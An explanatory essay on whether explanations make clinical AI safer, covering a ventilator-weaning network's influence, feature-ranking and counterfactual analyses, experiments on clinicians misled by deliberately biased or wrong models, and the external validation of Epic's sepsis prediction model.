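A slope describes how an error changes as each of the network's weights changes. The training example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its error, the curvature determines how far they move, and the test case's slope determines whether that movement makes the prediction better or worse. A positive result means the example makes that prediction worse.

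The group trained one network with data from patients whose extubation had failed and one without, then picked a test case on which the two disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples for this case came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential examples from such patients, more were harmful than helpful, so the group left these patients out of the training data.

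This is the only explanation in the study that changed the model. The people who saw it understood the problem and could act on it, but it is weak evidence. There were 249 such patients, and if the group added them all, they would make up about 12% of the training set. If each patient supplied a similar number of records, about two of any 15 examples would come from these patients by chance, so three is not surprising. The explanation also covered only one case, which the preferred network got right. A case that it got wrong might have supported the opposite conclusion. A stronger test would count how often each network recommended removal too early across all the test patients.

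The exclusion also affected the test set, which is a bigger problem. According to the first report, Jia and colleagues excluded all 249 patients before they drew the 231 patients for the test set, and they had already excluded everyone who died in hospital. The network's AUC therefore comes only from patients who survived and did not need the tube back, and it does not measure how often the network would have approved the removals that failed. Leaving the failed cases out of training is defensible because their labels are doubtful, but they belong in the test, since premature removal is one of the two dangers the model is meant to reduce. *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024), by other researchers, presents a system designed to predict these failures.

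### A ranking that doctors expected

Jia and colleagues ranked the network's inputs with a method called DeepLIFT to show that the network relies on sensible factors. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference patient, and divides the difference among the 25 inputs. The reference patient was imaginary, with every input set to its lowest value in the data. The researchers averaged the results over all patients.

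Level of sedation ranked first, followed by the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. A published checklist for taking patients off ventilators includes similar factors. Its first item is that the patient be "cooperative and pain free", which heavy sedation prevents, and its third covers oxygen and airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero, as the group had also expected.

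A faulty model could produce an equally reassuring list. A ranking of the pneumonia model's inputs would have included asthma, which doctors agree matters, without showing that the model had its effect backwards. DeepLIFT gives each score a plus or minus sign, but averaging the scores can hide an input that shifts the prediction in the wrong direction for some patients.

The choice of reference causes another difficulty. In this network, an input's score is roughly its value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it. An input at its minimum therefore scores zero however much the network depends on it. One patient, a 78-year-old woman, was taking no breaths of her own. A doctor would see that as a strong reason to leave the tube in, but the input scored zero. Similarly, if one gender is coded as 0 and the other as 1, gender scores zero for everyone in the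 first group. Jia and colleagues took the low scores to show that the model does not rely on sensitive attributes, but the scores are weak evidence for that.

Adebayo and colleagues note that in some networks DeepLIFT is equivalent to multiplying each input by the network's sensitivity to it. Maps made that way still showed the bird after randomization. The York group could have scrambled its network's weights and ranked the inputs again. If sedation and oxygen had stayed at the top, the match with the checklist would have depended little on what the network had learned. Jia and colleagues cite the randomization checks but report no such test. They point out that researchers have no agreed way to grade explanation methods. For instance, plain sensitivity maps and Grad-CAM both passed Adebayo's checks, but in another comparison only Grad-CAM stood out.

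### Counterfactuals as a test of robustness

The group used counterfactuals to test how easily the network's prediction flips. The more a patient's data have to change to flip it, the more robust the network is. If changing one input were enough, a single mistyped reading could lead to a patient being taken off the ventilator. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), compares this to a "single point of failure", which safety engineers in the nuclear industry learned to design out.

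They tested this on the 78-year-old woman, whose score of 0.93 meant she should stay on the ventilator. A program searched for altered versions of her data that would bring the score below 0.5. Versions A to C below come from the safety study, and D comes from the thesis.

| Version | Inputs changed | Breathing trial | Own breaths per minute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | No result | 0 | 0.93 |
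| A | 5 | Completed | 0 | 0.44 |
| B | 9 | Completed | 24 | 0.17 |
| C | 5 | Completed | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | 7 | No result | 21 | 0.46 |

At least five inputs changed in every version, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness for this patient. They add that a proper robustness score would need many more patients.

Even for her, five is only the smallest number of changes the search found. The program looks for versions that are close to the original, change few inputs, are plausible and differ from one another, and these aims can conflict. It also makes some changes that barely affect the score. In version B, it lowered her blood oxygen from 124 to 118, but when the researchers put it back to 124, the score only moved from 0.168 to 0.169. If some of the changes in A or C have as little effect, four or fewer would have been enough.

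This kind of search can prove that a network is fragile by finding a change to one input that flips its output, but failing to find one proves little unless the search was exhaustive. An exhaustive search is easy for single inputs, because the researchers can vary each one across its whole range while holding the others fixed. It is harder for combinations, because there are 12,650 ways to choose four inputs out of 25 and most inputs can take many values. Mathematical verification, which Jia and colleagues mention as a complement to explanations, can sometimes establish that no flip exists within a given distance.

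Versions A and C also describe a patient who could hardly exist, because she has completed a spontaneous breathing trial while taking no breaths of her own. These are the two versions with only five changes, so the headline number comes from data that doctors would rarely see. That number might still be relevant to recording errors, which can produce impossible combinations, but it is a poor guide to how the network treats real patients.

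Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could also help doctors at the bedside by drawing attention to what would have to improve. Doctors would need to use them with care, because several of the inputs are settings that the doctor controls. All four versions lower one of the airway pressures, which a doctor can do by turning a dial. The score would then move towards readiness even if the patient's lungs had not recovered.

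### Predicting readiness or reading the doctors' decision

The breathing trial raises a doubt about the whole model, because a network given the trial's result may be detecting a decision that doctors have largely made. Doctors usually order a trial when they think the patient may be ready, and a completed trial is often the last step before they remove the tube. The ventilator's mode may also reveal the decision, because doctors change it as they reduce support. The records also include periods of non-invasive ventilation, when the tube is normally already out.

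The group's first report presents the model as a way to prompt doctors to start a breathing trial. For that purpose, only predictions made before any trial matter, but the overall AUC mixes them with later and probably easier ones. To check how well the network predicts before a trial, the researchers could score those earlier hours separately, or retrain it without the trial result and the mode. A network that relies on completed trials would also repeat their errors. Kuo, Chiu and colleagues report in *Improvement in the Prediction of Ventilator Weaning Outcomes* that 25% to 40% of patients pass a trial but still fail to come off the ventilator.

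The feature ranking could not have exposed this problem. Doctors expect a completed trial and a change of ventilator mode to matter, so the ranking for a network that copies doctors would match their checklist.

### From the model to the ward

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations have a valuable role in assuring safety but are "not sufficient in themselves". Nobody had used the model on patients, and they say their evidence does not justify using it on them, because such a model will often need clinical trials as well as regulatory approval. They also accept that an explanation describes what a model does without showing that the model should do it, which leaves that judgement to clinicians.

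Even a complete version of their argument would cover only the network. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that AMLAS and similar methods help to show that the AI component is safe, but do not fully address how clinicians and the AI reach a diagnosis together. For example, the ventilator diagram does not cover automation bias, although AMLAS tells developers to allow for it when they set the requirements.

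The alternative is to start from what could go wrong on the ward. Jia did this in the same thesis for a model that recommends doses of drugs to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Jia identified sudden changes of dose as a hazard and found that the model recommended them. Redesigning the model to account for the previous dose made these changes less common. The safety case also covers the doctor's training and the infusion pump, either of which might stop a bad recommendation from reaching the patient. This model has not had a clinical trial either.

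*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends safety cases to more capable systems. It draws on the York sepsis study, a 2025 paper about AI safety cases that McDermid co-wrote, and templates for the most advanced general-purpose models. Some of those templates are for "inability arguments", which are meant to show that a model can't cause a certain kind of harm. That approach may work for cyberattacks, but it doesn't suit a ventilator model, which can hurt a patient simply by being wrong.

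*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* deals with AI agents that manage part of a patient's care over a long period. An agent that was safe at first may stop being safe as the patient's condition changes, even if its software stays the same. The proposed safety case is therefore used to judge whether a particular agent should keep acting for a particular patient. It must state what the agent may do, when it must give up control, and who will step in and how quickly. It also requires a record of the agent's actions and unfinished tasks that survives software updates and handovers, so that whoever takes over knows what is left to do.

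## Biased diagnostic models: do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The clinician who reads a diagnostic model's output is often the last person who can keep a faulty model from harming a hospital patient. The FDA and its partners expect clinicians to be better at preventing this harm if they can see the model's logic. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that expectation in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and the researchers deliberately made some of the models faulty.

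The participants worked through nine cases online. Each described a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Participants saw the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged which of three conditions had caused the failure: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A case could have more than one cause.

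According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the researchers used no AI in the first two cases, to measure a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw the prediction alone.

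One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained a model to predict age from the X-ray and presented it to participants as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The maps therefore accurately showed what the model relied on, which no clinician would accept as a sign of pneumonia.

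Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Heat map | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
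| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Accuracy fell to about 62% when clinicians saw the biased models' predictions, and was about 64% when they also saw heat maps. The difference was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes zero, so the heat maps may not have helped, but it also includes a gain of seven points, which would have restored more than half of the lost accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heat maps are not a dependable safeguard, but weaker evidence that they are useless.

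Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear of it. The biased models mainly led participants to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. The university shows one example, an X-ray of a patient without pneumonia. The heat map highlights areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

### Why participants missed the fault

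The explanations accurately reflected the model and participants were free to ignore its predictions, so the problem was that participants didn't recognize the fault. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the maps were obvious and expected participants to notice the fault, which was "surprisingly not the case".

Participants may have missed the bias partly because they were not looking for it. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know that models can rely on irrelevant features may take a bright patch over the collarbone for a quirk of the display.

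It is unclear how far the result applies to a real ward. The participants answered a web survey, so they could not re-examine a patient and their mistakes put nobody at risk. Their median age was 34, younger than average for the profession. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, and radiologists, who specialize in reading X-rays, might have understood the heat maps better. The participants saw heat maps on six cases at most and had little training in reading them. The researchers tested no other kind of explanation, and they suggest that a description in words might work better.

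The study also used an unusual mix of models, with half of the predictions coming from biased ones. Participants therefore had reason to become wary of all the models, which could have hidden some of the benefit of heat maps on the standard ones.

### Automation bias

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly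 when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

Twelve errors in 40 is a lot for a real product, and a radiologist who met that many in practice might stop trusting it. Still, most readers in the experiment could grade mammograms well, and wrong suggestions led them to grade incorrectly. An explanation would have to counteract that effect.

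An explanation can make a doctor more likely to accept a model's wrong diagnosis. Suppose a patient has heart failure, which can cloud the lungs with fluid, and a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, which also clouds the lungs. The heat map highlights the cloudy area. The doctor looks there, sees the cloudiness and feels more confident in the diagnosis, even though heart failure is just as likely to cause it. The map may accurately show what the model relied on, but it gives the doctor no reason to prefer pneumonia to heart failure.

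An explanation can also give us the false impression that we understand a black box better because we have been given reasons for its output. Babic and colleagues, whose critique is summarized in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call this "ersatz understanding". *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may also read cause and effect into an explanation that reports only a correlation.

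An explanation can make people agree with the model more often, or it can help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the second effect helps them catch errors, but the first also raises average accuracy when the model is usually right, so a trial that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish the two. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical experiments as showing that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell good advice from bad.

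*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations improved participants' overall results, but there was no sign that they made participants better at spotting errors.

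### Heat maps that improved accuracy

The strongest result in favour of heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions, abnormal spots that can be cancer, on 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays had at least one lesion. Every radiologist saw a score from the same model, and a random half also saw a heat map. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist judged correctly and the same share for X-rays without lesions. It was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The radiologists who saw heat maps took no longer over each X-ray than those who didn't.

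The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the model's correct predictions than those without (82.1% versus 72.4%), but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% versus 57.7%). The second difference may not mean much, because the model's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that heat maps helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes.

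Senoner and colleagues ran the same experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who checked pictures of circuit boards for defects. Here the heat maps helped with both correct and wrong predictions. Workers followed 98.6% of the correct ones, up from 93.5% without them, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, up from 86.4%. A likely reason for the difference is that a worker can look at the highlighted spot on the board and see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch of lung may still not know whether it contains a lesion.

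This would also explain why the Michigan heat maps helped so little. They showed that the model was using the wrong part of the picture, but not which diagnosis was right. A participant who distrusted the map still had to diagnose the patient, and without any AI, participants did that correctly only 73% of the time.

Other trials have found no benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance, and because the heat map always came last, some of the gain could be the effect of reading the scans a third time. The reviewers rated only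 eight of the studies they covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested people who were not medical experts, and another surveyed clinicians' opinions.

### Explanations written by language models

A large language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which is close to what the Michigan team hoped might work better than a picture. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, then several years old, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

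The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than that of the group who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five diagnoses barely helped. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The list may look complete and so discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

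Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, which is no improvement on the 25% to 31% they followed when given almost no explanation.

Some of the advantage may also have come from the model being right more often. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15, and one extra correct answer could raise the accuracy of radiologists who mostly follow correct advice by up to five percentage points. When the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct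 still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it remains unclear how much the extra correct answer contributed.

Other experiments with written explanations are less encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors first saw a language model's answer and later its reasoning. Misleading answers hindered the doctors' diagnoses, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm, although the estimates are very imprecise. Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, even though the explanations had a fair number of errors. Expertise seems to give some protection. In skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, such explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

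A language model's stated reasons can also be unfaithful, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, because the model writes them the same way it writes everything else.

One way around this is to give doctors something they can check without trusting the model, such as sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a language-model assistant for dermatology that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). In their experiment, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw the assistant's answers with sources, rated whether each source supported the answer it was cited for, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

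The ratings make it possible to see when they changed their minds.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to be swayed by the sources. Among the questions that three physicians had rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when they judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% when they judged that none did. But in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer.

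These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in the source. No group saw the answers without sources, so the experiment can't show whether the sources did more good than harm. It does show that the average can be higher even when the help is dangerous in a group of cases.

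### Training and warnings

Most of the Michigan participants did not know that models could be biased, but a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 suggests that training alone would not protect clinicians from a model's errors. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14.0 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

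The trial did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. But the doctors in it were still misled after 20 hours of training, which is more than most hospitals are likely to spend teaching staff to use one kind of software.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), tested warnings instead. In it, 72 trained doctors again worked through six cases with three planted errors. Half were told how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests. For each case, this group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

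The traffic light shows the doctor which answers to doubt, something the heat maps may have failed to do, but it does not explain ChatGPT's reasoning. It could also mislead doctors, because the three other models may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and a green light on a wrong answer would probably be as persuasive as a convincing explanation.

### The case against explaining single predictions

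Two years before the Michigan results, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They accept that explanations can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general, but argue that someone looking at an explanation for a single patient usually cannot tell whether it is sensible, and so relies on intuition.

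In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty before they reply to it. A heat map may highlight a region where a doctor recognizes a kidney, while the model is responding to something else there.

The difficulty shrinks when someone examines many cases together. Two hundred pneumonia predictions with a highlighted collarbone suggest a fault, where a single one might be a fluke, and an auditor can then test for the fault by altering the images. Researchers traced the X-ray shortcuts in COVID-19 models this way. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws.

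Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because each entry in a patient's record has a clear meaning. If an explanation names body mass index and glucose as the reasons for a prediction, a doctor can consider whether they make sense for this patient. This is a fair point, although a model can use a sensible input in the wrong direction, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. An experiment like the Michigan one, but with patient records instead of X-rays, would test this reply.

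They also think that doctors who see individual explanations can report odd ones so that somebody can look for a wider fault. This would combine the two uses that Ghassemi's group keeps apart. But it depends on doctors noticing odd explanations, and most of the evidence so far suggests that they often don't.

On human bias, Cinà and colleagues compare explanations to p-values, the standard measure of whether a result could be chance. Researchers often misuse p-values, but few people conclude that science should give up significance testing. They think the proper response is better training and design. The comparison shows that misuse is no reason to stop research on explanations. But a hospital deciding whether to show its doctors a particular explanation now needs to know whether they make fewer serious mistakes with it.

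Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace clinical testing. They add that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of normal practice, so it makes sense to use explanations first to discard clinically implausible models. This screening would again fall to developers, who would examine the model as a whole.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A clinician can make a mistake by following a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one, and an explanation can prevent one kind of mistake but cause the other. A hospital needs to count both to tell whether an explanation does more good than harm. The following numbers are invented.

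Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. Without an explanation, clinicians catch 40% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the 900 correct ones. With an explanation they become more critical, so they catch 50% of the wrong ones but reject 7% of the correct ones. For simplicity, this example assumes that clinicians who catch an error then reach the right diagnosis, and that those who reject a correct diagnosis reach a wrong one.

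| Mistake | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong output | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Rejected a correct output | 45 | 63 | +18 |
| Total | 105 | 113 | +8 |

The explanation helped clinicians catch a quarter more of the model's errors, and they still made eight more mistakes overall. There are nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so a small rise in unnecessary doubt outweighs a much larger rise in the share of errors caught. As a formula:

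change in mistakes = (correct outputs × rise in share rejected) − (wrong outputs × rise in share caught)

With these numbers, that is 900 × 0.02 − 100 × 0.10 = 8.

Whether an explanation that makes clinicians more sceptical reduces mistakes depends on how often the model is wrong. If this model had been wrong 200 times instead of 100, clinicians given the same explanation would have caught 20 more errors and wrongly rejected 16 more correct outputs, for four fewer mistakes overall. The explanation breaks even when the model is wrong about one time in six, and below that rate it causes more mistakes than it prevents.

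Whether the explanation helps also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that following a wrong output means missing a cancer, and rejecting a correct one means ordering an unnecessary scan. The explanation then prevents ten missed cancers but leads to 18 unnecessary scans, which most people would consider a good exchange. If a missed cancer counts as ten units of harm and an unnecessary scan as one, total harm falls from 645 units to 563. The explanation reduces total harm whenever following a wrong output is more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. If following a wrong output instead means an unnecessary scan, and rejecting a correct one means a missed cancer, the same explanation prevents ten unnecessary scans but causes 18 missed cancers.

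The same formula applies to the real figures from Senoner and colleagues, because their model was also wrong on one case in ten. Per 1,000 X-rays, the heat maps would lead radiologists to reject about 87 fewer correct outputs and follow about seven more wrong ones, a net reduction of roughly 80 mistakes. The heat maps made radiologists less sceptical of the model, which helped because the model was usually right. The same shift could be harmful with a model as bad as the biased ones in the Michigan study.

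The experiment also shows why the total number of mistakes can be misleading. On the 50 X-rays, the model alone made five mistakes, while the average radiologist with heat maps made between ten and eleven. But the model missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one in ten of them. Most of the radiologists' extra mistakes were false alarms, which usually lead to a further scan.

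## The Epic sepsis model: disclosing performance instead of reasoning

To count mistakes this way, a hospital has to know how often a model is wrong among its own patients. The developer's figures for a sepsis alert installed in hundreds of American hospitals turned out to be a poor guide to this error rate.

Sepsis is organ failure brought on by an infection. Hospitals want early warning of it because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and the software can alert staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. By 2021,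 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The model was a logistic regression, the same readable type that the pneumonia team chose over its neural network. Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and medications.

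Epic let hospital administrators see the sepsis model's full formula and posted accuracy figures on a website for customers. Its documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Clinicians could "hover to see what parameters it takes into account", two Epic clinicians wrote in the company's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021). Epic also supplied hospitals with a tool for testing the model on their own patients.

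### The test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic suggested. The counts below are calculated from their published figures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
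| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, far below the range Epic had reported.

Even these numbers overstate the alert's usefulness, because doctors had already noticed most of the cases it caught. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. People who see that many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts, which is known as alert fatigue.

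Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone define sepsis imprecisely and not in the way that matters to patients.

### Why the list of factors could not reveal this

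A clinician who hovered over a high score would have seen a list of sensible contributing factors, such as a fast heart rate and an abnormal blood count. These are signs of sepsis but also of many other conditions, and the list can't show how many patients with the same readings turn out not to have sepsis. The model raised no alert for the 1,709 cases it missed, so nothing prompted clinicians to look at the factors.

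Reading the whole formula would not have been enough either, because its accuracy depends on the patients. Other researchers tested the same formula at nine hospitals in one network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs for these hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, had the lowest AUCs.

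The number of false alarms also depends on how common sepsis is among a hospital's patients, though doctors would see the same explanations at any hospital. At Michigan, the alert caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients. At those rates, if 66 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alert would flag 22 of them and 159 others, or about eight patients for each one with sepsis. If only 30 in 1,000 have sepsis, it would flag 10 of them and 165 others, or about 18 patients for each one with sepsis.

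One useful clue among the inputs was antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. An attentive reader could have guessed from this that some alerts would come too late to help, much as the ventilator model's use of breathing trials suggests that it relied partly on doctors' decisions. But researchers had to test the model to find out how much this mattered. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers used only data from before patients had any tests or treatment for sepsis, the model did no better than a coin toss. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases at two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

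### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The company said a low threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Jercich gives the statement at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

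The point about thresholds is correct, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it would still be 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases, and probably more.

Epic has better support from a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients received antibiotics sooner when the warning system was on, without an increase in harmful treatment. The alert went to both pharmacists and emergency department clinicians. A mediocre score can evidently still help if the right people see it and have a specific action to take. The Michigan study could not measure this effect because it looked back at old records.

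Later tests mostly found accuracy similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the first model, covering 922,754 patients, and got an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). They also compared Epic's figures for other models with outside results. The figures were close for the deterioration index, which predicts which patients will become critically ill (0.80 from Epic, 0.79 outside), but not for an end-of-life model (0.89 from Epic, 0.76 outside). A hospital that had only Epic's figures could not have told which one was reliable.

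### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, a gradient-boosted model. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, so nobody can read it as a simple formula. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition of sepsis based on organ function and suspected infection, and lets each hospital retrain it on local records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the model's threshold at each one so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

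| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Median hours ahead of clinicians | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The second version of Epic's model was less readable than the first but performed better at every site. The type of model may not be the main reason, since Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training. Still, a hospital that had insisted on a readable formula would have kept the worse alert. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

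The table also shows why one hospital's settings don't transfer to another. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

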